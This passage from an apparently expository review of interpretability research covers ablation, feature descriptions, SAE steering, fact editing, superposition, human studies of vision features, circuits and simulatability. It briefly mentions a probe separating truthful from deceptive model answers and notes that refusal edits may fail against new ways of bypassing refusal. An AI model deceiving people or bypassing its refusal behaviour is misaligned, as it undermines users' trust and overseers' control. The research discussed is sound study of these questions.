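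The third method suggests that activation and effect are related, though this result is often cited as evidence that they aren't. That method also relies only on what activates the neurons, and it worked well. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. So the audit mainly shows that OpenAI's explanations were poor descriptions of what activates the neurons on these inputs. With an accurate description, it might have been possible to find the right neurons, at least as a large group (20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is nearly 1,300 neurons).

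In the first half of the audit, Huang and colleagues also trained a probe on 16 neurons with similar explanations, and it reached an F1 score of 0.73. A probe trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. A trained probe can apparently recover a concept from almost any handful of neurons, so researchers who find one in a particular group learn little about what the network does with it.

### Switching units off

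Ablation means switching a unit off to see how much worse the network performs, as Oikarinen and Weng did with the channels of ResNet-50. It is a cruder intervention, but researchers have used it for longer.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class of image are the ones that matter. They measured each unit's selectivity as

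(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage from ablation. In a convolutional network trained on ten classes of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units mattered less. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units, or the inputs that activate units most, may be misleading.

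That would undermine much of the work on activation prediction, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, soon showed that the conclusion depends on how one measures damage. They ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy barely moved, from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points. Overall accuracy hides such losses because it averages over all 365 classes, so a 23-point loss on one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

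Zhou and colleagues found that more selective units caused larger drops on the class they affected most. With 365 classes, some class will show a drop by chance, so the size of the worst drop slightly overstates a unit's effect. But chance wouldn't explain why removing a bed unit caused drops on bedrooms and youth hostels. Someone who knew only what activates that unit could have predicted quite well what would go wrong without it. These units were in the last convolutional layer, close to the output, where the third inference should be safest.

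A small effect from ablating one unit is also hard to interpret. If two units both respond to beds, removing either may change nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes many of the conflicting results to reliance on single-unit ablation. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes a different approach, penalizing selectivity during training. Experiments with this method show that networks don't need selective units and that learning them sometimes makes a network worse. These results concern what networks need to learn, so a trained network that contains a bed unit may still depend on it.

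The effect of an edit also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, although the average might seem less disruptive.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) ablated units in groups to get around the problem of backups. For each class of image and each layer of four convolutional networks, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by selectivity and average activation. They trained a probe on each group, then switched the group off and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. Probes did best on the most selective groups, including units that respond to everything except the class. Ablation did the most damage when the group was both highly selective and highly active. Removing one such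 group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, but removing units that respond to everything except the class did not affect how well the network identified that class.

Some of this pattern is built into the method, since zeroing a very active unit is a bigger change than zeroing a barely active one. The finding that probes and ablation pick out different units is more robust, and it has since appeared in language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that separates truthful from deceptive answers. The SAE features the probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those the model's output was most sensitive to. Ablating features that were in both groups changed the model's answer much more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

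### Describing units by their effects

If the inputs that activate a unit are a weak guide to its effect on the output, an explanation could describe that effect directly. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of describing neurons and SAE features in four language models. The standard way starts from the texts that activate a feature most. The second multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word scores, to list the words the feature promotes. The third amplifies the feature and lists the words whose scores change most.

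The team tested every description on both inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced higher activations on average than the second five. In the output test, as in *SAEExplainer*, a judge chose which of three options held the texts written with the feature amplified, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

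Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, while those based on effects generally did better on the output test. For one group of SAE features in Gemma-2, the judge was right 49% of the time with the standard descriptions and about 55% and 57% of the time with the two new kinds. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the standard descriptions fail to capture a feature's effect. That seems too harsh for these features, since the judge did 16 points better with the standard descriptions than by guessing, and only 6 to 7 points worse than with the new ones.

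One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a reader would not conclude from either description alone. Among 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar in 41 cases. In 23, the output description was a broader version of the input description. In another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in the remaining 13 they had no clear relation.

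Information about outputs can also help predict activations. In some SAEs, up to 29% of features had no known activating input, so an activation-prediction test couldn't score them. Prompts based on the output descriptions activated 62% of such features from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those from its intermediate processing layers.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sort features by role. Their input score is the share of a feature's most activating words that are also among the 20 words its direction favours. Their output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of those favoured words. Few features score high on both. Early layers contain mostly features with high input scores, later layers contain mostly features with high output scores, and features in the middle layers tend to score low on both.

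An early feature for the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A later feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. The hair feature's activations may still be predictable despite its input score of 0, since it might be reliably active just before the word "hair" is due. The scores show that features often respond to one set of words and promote another, which is a good reason to describe both, but they don't show that predictable features have no effect.

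### Steering

A more practical test is steering, which means temporarily amplifying a feature to influence a model's output. If researchers know what a feature does, they should be able to use it this way. SAE features had performed poorly on AxBench, a benchmark that scores how well steered text includes the intended concept, follows instructions and remains fluent. Arad and colleagues suspected that the features had been badly chosen, so they kept only those with high output scores.

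| Method, on Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered features with AxBench's original figures. Filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 when compared with their own rerun. The filtered scores also leave out the concepts whose features didn't pass the filter. Checking a feature's effect before using it clearly helps, but asking the model in plain English still works about twice as well.

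Better rankings of features may not solve this. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ways of choosing which features to amplify and found that, with each one, adding more of the top-ranked features eventually stopped improving the results. Past a certain number, features with little or even the opposite effect outweighed the useful ones.

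Steering can be a fair test of whether someone knows a feature's effect, but it is a less convincing test of understanding. A researcher could amplify a thousand features, keep the ten that do something useful, and not know why they work.

### Editing facts

Editing permanently changes a model's weights, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Rome instead of Seattle. This looks like the kind of test Lazebnik had in mind when he compared understanding with the ability to repair a radio. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding also covers practical goals such as control, provided that people use knowledge of the mechanism to achieve them. For years, researchers who believed they had found where a network stores something would edit that location and, if the behaviour changed as expected, treat the result as confirmation.

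Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. To locate each fact they used causal tracing. The method first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923. It then adds random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which reduced the probability to 0.001. Finally it runs the noisy prompt again but restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

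(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, their tracing effect would be 0.5, and one would say those layers carry much of the fact.

The researchers then used the editing method ROME to write a false fact into GPT-J at one layer at a time. ROME's inventors had used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. If tracing shows where a fact can be changed, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

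These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. It achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the result also held for harder measures, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and left facts about similar subjects unchanged. It also held for a second model, a second dataset and other editing methods.

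Writing in a new fact may have little to do with where the old one is, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to answer correctly despite noise in the prompt. The last of these closely imitates causal tracing, and it was the only one to show a noticeable relationship. Even there, tracing explained only 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did.

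Their explanation is that a model builds up information about a fact gradually over many layers, and an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute. Similarly, one could make a radio play a different song by wiring in a recording anywhere between the tuner and the loudspeaker. This would show that the signal passes through that point, but not that the radio selects its station there.

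Causal tracing was of some use for editing. It had drawn attention to the last word of the subject ("Needle" in the example), and ROME does work better on average when it edits the model's representation of that word. But Hase and colleagues argue that finding where the model carries a fact, as tracing tries to do, is a different problem from finding where an edit can best change it. A good answer to either may be of little help with the other.

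### A usable lever

An edit can also produce the right output for the wrong reason. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that editing methods find whatever change most easily produces the target words, and that this change may be a meaningless shortcut. In its example, an edit is meant to change the model's answer for the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model also answers "English" when the query asks which language is *not* her mother tongue, which it shouldn't do if it had learned the new fact. An edit that only links her name to the word "English" would produce this error but still pass the standard test.

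Edits can also damage behavior they weren't meant to change. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing 1% of a model's weights can sharply reduce its performance on other tasks, and that editing can strengthen biases against some demographic groups. A user who wants to correct one fact would consider this a failure of control, even if the edit corrected the fact.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limits of such evidence with refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. If changing some activations makes the model refuse, the experiment shows that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that those activations are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change will still work against a new method of bypassing refusal.

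A successful edit shows that changing a particular part of the model changes its output in the intended way. That is sometimes enough, as when a developer wants to turn off one unwanted behavior and can check the result thoroughly. As evidence of understanding, though, it has the same weakness as a correct forced choice, because it is possible to succeed without knowing how the model works. A failed edit is ambiguous too. Someone who knew that a model stored a fact in twenty places would understand the model better than most people, but would still fail to change the fact by editing only one of them.

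Editing would be a better test if the person had to predict the results beforehand. Someone who knew about the twenty copies would then get credit for predicting that a single edit will fail. Hase and colleagues list three things that a successful edit doesn't establish by itself: that edits succeed in proportion to how strongly the evidence points to a place, that editing there is necessary, and that it's the best place to edit. To address these gaps, researchers could make the same edit at places where the explanation implies it should fail, and at places chosen without the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did with random neurons. They could ask for predictions about paraphrases, negations and unrelated tasks as well as the target sentence. They could also give the same questions to people who haven't seen the explanation, since anyone might guess that an edit about the Space Needle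 won't affect arithmetic.

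## Whether results for single units carry over to features and circuits

The fourth inference, from single units to the whole network, assumes that units are the right pieces to study and that understanding them is enough to understand how they work together. If units are the wrong pieces, high scores on them don't show that anyone understands the network, and low scores don't show that it is hard to understand.

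### Three disappointing results

The vision studies produced three disappointing results, each of which would carry over to features only under its own conditions. Feature visualizations help people less than ordinary photographs do, larger networks don't have clearer units, and people's accuracy drops sharply on less extreme photographs.

Researchers can visualize a pattern across many units as easily as a single unit, by maximizing a weighted sum of the units' activations. Whether the result about visualizations carries over to features depends on why visualizations fail. If they fail because a unit responds to several things and the picture shows only one, they should work better for features that respond to a single thing. If they fail because the pictures look strange, they will fail for features too. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* provides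 some evidence for the second explanation. Visualizations helped people significantly more on a ResNet-50 trained to resist small image changes than on the ordinary version, though photographs still helped far more on both.

The result about scale is an average over units. It would carry over to features only if they also stayed equally hard to understand as networks grow. But a larger network could have much clearer features even if its units were just as mixed as a smaller one's. The average also hides differences between layers. In the two networks trained on 400 million images, people did better on units in later layers, but this pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on less data. The researchers suggest that large-scale training may make later layers clearer and earlier ones less clear.

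The drop on less extreme photographs would carry over to features if they, like units, respond to different things at different strengths. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50, for example, responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs. If most of the drop comes from mixtures like this, separating them should reduce it, but if it comes from the smaller difference in activation between the two photographs, it will remain. Repeating the percentile test with features would help to settle this. The closest experiment in the sources is an informal comparison by Bricken and colleagues, in which one of the researchers scored how easy 162 neurons and features of a language model were to interpret, using examples from the whole range of activation. The features were substantially easier to interpret, but the evidence is weak because there was only one judge, who had helped to develop the method.

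### The same information in different directions

The nine-model study openly states its main assumption, that the network encodes each feature in a single unit rather than in a pattern across many. It defends this assumption by noting that people do better than chance. Their success shows that units carry some recognizable information, but people could also beat chance on a unit that responds to two or three unrelated things.

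A two-unit network is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces the activations (1, 1)/√2, or about 0.71 on each unit, and a photograph of a car produces (1, −1)/√2, or about 0.71 on unit 1 and −0.71 on unit 2.

| Measurement | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Unit 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| (Unit 1 + unit 2) / √2 | 1 | 0 |
| (Unit 1 − unit 2) / √2 | 0 | 1 |

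The photographs of the dog and the car activate unit 1 equally, so even someone who knew everything about the network would do no better than chance in a forced choice about which activates it more. If the experimenter asks instead which photograph produces the larger sum of the two units' activations, the task becomes trivial. The two tasks use the same network and photographs and differ only in the direction along which the experimenter measures.

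Units still aren't arbitrary, because many networks apply a function to each unit separately, most commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. That would turn the car's activations into (0.71, 0), and the sum divided by √2 would be 0.5 for the car instead of 0. Applying the function to each unit separately may lead training to line features up with units. The main stream of activations in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no such step, so the case for studying its individual units is weaker.

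### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

With two features and two units, a researcher only has to find the right directions. Superposition makes this harder, because the network represents more features than it has units. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, measuring along its own direction gives 1, and measuring along each of the others gives −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. When two are active, measuring along either of their directions gives only 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

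Anthropic distinguishes two ways a network can spread a representation over many units, composition and superposition. In composition, a network might represent a red square with one unit for red and another for square, and reuse both units for other objects. A person who understood those two units would also understand how the network represents red squares. In superposition, the units don't have separate meanings that can be combined in this way.

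Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most popular tool for undoing superposition. An SAE takes the list of activations x from one layer and computes a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here f is a function that sets most entries to zero. A second step tries to rebuild the original activations from the few entries that remain:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the SAE treats it as one feature. Each entry of z gives how active that feature is. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

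‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalizes using many features at high activations. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the K largest entries. In the two-unit example, a successful SAE would find the sum and difference directions, which a person would then label "dog" and "car".

This objective does not measure whether people can understand the features. Researchers hope that the directions that reconstruct activations most sparsely are also the ones the network uses, and that people can make sense of them, but neither follows from the mathematics. The method also assumes that features are directions. If a network represented the time of day as a circle, an SAE could represent the circle only by splitting it into many short segments, each with its own feature.

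### People do better on features than on neurons

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), reports the most direct comparison of neurons and features using human participants. The final version recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of 392. On ResNet-50, participants chose the right photograph 76.2% of the time for neurons and 85.1% of the time for features. If we again assume that people either know the answer or guess, they knew it on about 52% of trials for neurons and 70% for features.

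The features came from factoring a layer's activations, not from an SAE. According to the 2024 version, the researchers took the 300 photographs that most activated each of 80 neurons. For each set of 300, they put the layer's activations in a table A, with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron in the layer, then approximated it as a product of two smaller tables, A ≈ UW, with no negative entries. Each row of W is a pattern across neurons, and U records how strongly each photograph shows each pattern. From each set, they kept the pattern that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

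So each feature was, roughly, the most common of the patterns its neuron responds to. This makes the comparison well matched, but it also favours the features. If a neuron responds to snow on 200 photographs and dogs on 100, the procedure keeps snow and drops dogs. People then do better on the feature partly because there is less to explain. A fuller test would measure how well people can predict the neuron's activation, or the whole layer's, from all the patterns together.

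In the 2024 version, the researchers also tried to stop participants from succeeding by ruling out the wrong photograph. They looked for weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from broader categories when that failed. Features kept their advantage, and accuracy on neurons in the last block fell sharply, although the overall difference between the two experiments wasn't statistically significant. In all three experiments, the advantage of features grew with depth.

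The researchers also set each neuron or feature to zero and measured how far the network's score for its predicted class fell. The score fell more for features than for neurons, again especially in deeper layers. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a feature is a pattern across many neurons, and removing it can take away much more of the layer's activity than switching off one neuron. A fairer comparison would change the layer's activity by the same amount in both cases.

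*Local vs distributed representations* calls its protocol a loose proxy for interpretability and says that it measures how visually coherent a set of images is. Still, the result shows that people who score poorly on a network's neurons would not necessarily do equally badly on its features.

### Six vision models compared on features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues went on to compare whole models, six vision transformers, by their SAE features. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. All four foundation models are about the size of ViT-B.

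The researchers trained an SAE on each model's final layer, with ten features for every unit and 38 active at a time. To compare similar features across models, they chose 559 photographs of different kinds of object and took the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of each photograph. Participants saw a synthetic image of the feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it is active in each. They either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in a short sentence. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

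The click task gives a localizability score. Let p be the share of the new photograph's pixels with a lower heatmap value than the pixel the participant clicked, and let m be the same share for the photograph's average heatmap value. Then

score = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose 70% of the pixels have below-average values, so m is 0.7. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 85% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75. A click on one with a higher value than only 35% scores 0.25. Because a click on an average pixel always scores 0.5, the researchers treat 0.5 as chance for every feature.

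But someone who clicks at random averages 0.40 in this example, not 0.5. Random clicks make every value of p equally likely, so the expected score is 0.75 − 0.5m. If a feature is active only in a small spot, so that 90% of pixels are below the average, random clicking averages 0.30. The scale is therefore stricter for features with small, concentrated activations. This makes the study's main finding more convincing, since the models with the most concentrated activations scored best.

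| Model | Localizability (%) | Rescored with other heatmaps (%) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) | Features found by a second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labelled) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 65% |
| ViT-B (labelled) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 80% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 51% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50% |
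| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 77% |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B. Their features were harder to locate, and people's descriptions of them agreed less. People felt most confident about DINOv2, whose features were the hardest to locate, so asking people whether they understood a feature would have been misleading.

The size of the gap depends on the method used to decide where a feature is active. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and both DINOv3 and CLIP moved ahead of ViT-S. The general pattern held, but the evidence that every foundation model is clearly worse is weaker than it appears from the first column.

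The researchers also conclude that the gap doesn't come from a trade-off with capability, because scores didn't correlate significantly with performance on any of three tasks. Six models are too few to establish that, since a correlation across six has to reach about 0.8 to be significant. The correlation between how well people's descriptions matched the images and how well a model divides scenes into objects was −0.77, so there could easily be a trade-off of that size. There is stronger evidence that people could locate a model's features better when those features were more concentrated within an image, with a correlation of 0.91.

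This study doesn't settle whether scale helps, since five of the models are about the same size. Only ViT-S and ViT-B differ mainly in size, and ViT-B, the larger model, did better by 5.7 points. The study also doesn't compare features with units, because the main experiment tested no units.

The last column of the table casts doubt on the idea that an SAE finds a network's real parts. The researchers trained a second SAE on each model from a different random start and counted a feature as found again if some feature in the second SAE pointed within 60 degrees of it. Only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 passed this lenient test. Localizability hardly changed when the researchers kept only the features that passed, so people found the unstable features about as easy to locate as the stable ones. Testing what people can predict apparently doesn't reveal which features another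 SAE would find.

### Features from nearly random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an SAE scores when it can't learn its features properly. It compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. The first version kept the feature directions (the columns of W_dec) at their random starting values. The second let each direction move only up to a limit. The third fixed W_enc, which determines the inputs each feature responds to, and learned the rest.

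The interpretability test was the detection task, with 100 new passages for each feature, half of which activated the feature at varying strengths. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.90, and the version with limited movement, whose features stay near-random, scored about 0.87. The two were also close on tests of how well single features pick out concepts (0.72 and 0.69) and of editing facts (0.72 and 0.73). If near-random features do this well, a good score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything meaningful.

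How random the features really were is open to question. The limit on movement was a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows an angle of about 37 degrees. In a layer with 2,304 units, that leaves plenty of room. Let r be the random starting direction and t some meaningful direction at right angles to it. Training can then reach

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

which has a similarity of 0.6 with t. By the standard of the six-model study, where 0.5 counted as a match, d and t would be the same feature. The SAE was also free to learn when to activate each feature, and the interpretability score depends on nothing else.

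The stricter versions did worse. With W_enc fixed at random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. On the editing test, completely fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. So the scores reflect some of what an SAE learns, but they don't distinguish fully learned directions from ones that could adjust only to a limited extent. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how the field evaluates SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves.

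Their other experiment used artificial data, so they knew the true features. They made each list of 100 numbers by adding together about 20 features from a set of 3,200, some common and some very rare. Four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. SAEs may do somewhat better on real networks, because the artificial data had one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas a typical SAE in the experiments on Gemma used about one for every 14. But the experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild activations reasonably well from mostly wrong features.

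Tests of vision SAEs have had similar problems. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted OpenAI's simulation score to images. They cut each photograph into 16 squares and had a model caption each square. A language model then explained a feature from the captions and predicted its activation on new squares. Across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset, the SAEs reconstructed 89 to 99% of the variance, but average simulation scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. The simulation score and its usual substitutes, such as how distinct the features' directions are, mostly did not correlate as expected, so a team could make its SAE look better or worse by choosing the metric.

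Some of the low scores may come from the SAEs themselves. Averaged by SAE type, the published scores are 0.08 for SAEs that kept about 20% of their features active, 0.26 for those that kept about half active, and 0.35 for those that kept under 1% active. Only the last group is sparse in the ordinary sense. The SAEs in the six-model study kept about 0.5% active. The captions also lose visual detail, so a low score may reflect a poor caption. Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score against people, but only with 16 participants and two features. The correlation was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

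### Features of the data or features of the model

Even if a sparse autoencoder gave the same features on every run and people predicted all their activations perfectly, the features could still reflect the data rather than the network's own computation.

Suppose a network processes photographs of dogs and cats, indoors and outdoors. It has one direction for each of these four properties, all at right angles and of length 1, and later layers use the animal and the place separately. A photograph of a dog outdoors produces the sum of the "dog" and "outdoors" directions. An SAE with one feature for each property would need two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. With a single "dog outdoors" feature, it would need an activation of only about 1.41, because the sum of the two directions has length √2. Four such combined features reconstruct the activations for every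 photograph perfectly at a lower penalty, so training favours them.

People would find "dog outdoors" easy to understand and would predict its activations almost perfectly, but no later layer uses it as a single piece of information. Someone explaining the network with the four combined features would have to describe each later step twice, once for dogs and once for cats, and might never notice that the network handles the place separately. Discovering this requires looking at what later layers do with the activations.

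Networks with random weights are an extreme case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It reviews similar false positives in neural network research, including a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs recover apparently interpretable features from untrained transformers. Text has a lot of structure, and random weights preserve some of it. A feature that is active on weekdays would therefore be easy to predict in such a network, even though the network has learned nothing about weekdays. Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network, and call this a very low bar.

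The best defense of SAEs is to change a feature and see how the model's output changes. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. Because an SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, they first record the error, x − x̂. They then change one feature, reconstruct the activations, add the error back, and pass the result to the rest of the model. Any change in the output therefore comes from the feature and not from the SAE's error. Suppressing features for a bird's markings changed the predicted species, and suppressing "sand" or "grass" removed that label from a scene without affecting other objects.

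They also looked at which images do not activate a feature. One CLIP feature is active on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest feature they found in DINOv2 was also active on Brazilian images, but the photographs that activated it most were of lamps.

These experiments show that at least some SAE features affect the output in sensible ways, which activation prediction can't show. But they don't quite answer the objection, because suppressing "dog outdoors" would also change the output sensibly, by removing both the dog and the outdoors. Random directions scored around 0.6 on Korznikov's editing test, so a successful edit should be compared with the same edit along a random direction.

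### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected units or features that carry out a computation, and explaining one means explaining both its parts and their connections.

The simplest worry is that errors add up. People in the first vision study chose correctly 92% of the time with natural photographs. Suppose, generously, that this means they understand each part of a circuit with probability 0.92. If the circuit has ten steps, all of them matter, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting the whole circuit right is

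0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

If we correct for guessing and use 0.84 instead, the chance of getting all ten right falls to about 0.17. To raise that chance to 90%, a person would need to be right about each one 99% of the time.

The calculation depends on an assumption about how the mistakes are related. The chance of getting everything right could be as high as 92% if the same misunderstanding causes all the mistakes, or as low as 20% if the mistakes tend to happen on different occasions. Someone who studies a circuit can also use one part to correct their reading of another. For example, if they think a unit detects plates but find that its main effect is to activate a unit for cars, they might check whether it detects wheels instead.

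A researcher can also understand how the parts of a network are connected without understanding the parts themselves. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognizes rectangles. Some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final part checks that there are four right angles. A researcher could discover that the final part is active only when all four of its inputs are, without knowing that the inputs stand for right angles. She would score badly on a test of what activates those inputs but would know something important about the computation.

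Many researchers first look for a circuit, a small part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole, and only then try to interpret its pieces. So poor scores on units don't rule out finding a circuit, although they may make the circuit hard to explain.

Méloux and colleagues tested whether this search leads to a single answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduce its behaviour perfectly.

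They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for each in the network. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second. They tested each algorithm with interchange interventions, the method that Huang and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL, and found both. In total, they found 159 ways of matching the algorithms' steps to the network's neurons, all with perfect scores.

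If one of these accounts is right about the steps the network takes, the other is wrong, yet no test in the experiment favours either. One response, which the paper discusses, is that this doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for many practical purposes, but anyone who accepts it can no longer say that the circuit is *the* mechanism. A network this small may allow more alternative explanations than one trained on a richer task.

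Borowski, Zimmermann, Colin and their colleagues all tested people on one unit or feature at a time. To test whether people understand a circuit, an experimenter could describe its parts and connections to one group, then ask how cutting one connection would affect a later part. A second group would get only the descriptions of the parts, and a third would get the right parts with the connections shuffled. If the first group did no better than the second, its success would come from the parts alone. The questions should include cuts whose effects differ between rival circuits. In the XOR network, for instance, an experimenter could cut a neuron that some of the 85 circuits need and others leave out, then check who predicted that the output would stay the same.

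## Forecasting the model's behaviour as a test

Most people who use a network see its answers, not its activations, and they usually want an explanation to give them some idea of how an answer would change with a different input. Some researchers therefore test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's output rather than the activations of its units. Success on this test doesn't have to be extrapolated from a unit to the output, or from single units to the whole network. But people can often predict what a model will do without the explanation or any knowledge of what happens inside the model.

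### Simulatability and uplift

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict a model's outputs. Researchers measure it by forward simulation (predicting the output for a new input) or counterfactual simulation (predicting it after an edit to an input already seen). Over n items, the observer's accuracy with an explanation e is

A(e) = (number of predictions that match the model's actual output) / n

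This number means little by itself. The film-review classifier in *Evaluating Explainable AI* labels reviews correctly as positive or negative 81% of the time. Someone who judged every review correctly would therefore predict the classifier's output 81% of the time without knowing anything about it. The more useful quantity is uplift:

uplift = A(e) − A(no explanation)

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measure how much better an observer predicts a model's behaviour with an explanation than without it. The observer otherwise has the same information in both conditions. A negative value means that the explanation misled the observer.

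### People predicting a classifier

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one that predicts from personal records whether someone earns more than $50,000. Participants made predictions before and after seeing explanations. In the forward test, the explained examples differed from the test items, so that an explanation couldn't reveal the answer. Half the items were ones the classifier got wrong, so always choosing the correct label would score only 50%. Participants also had to answer every item, so that a method couldn't score well by covering only a few easy cases.

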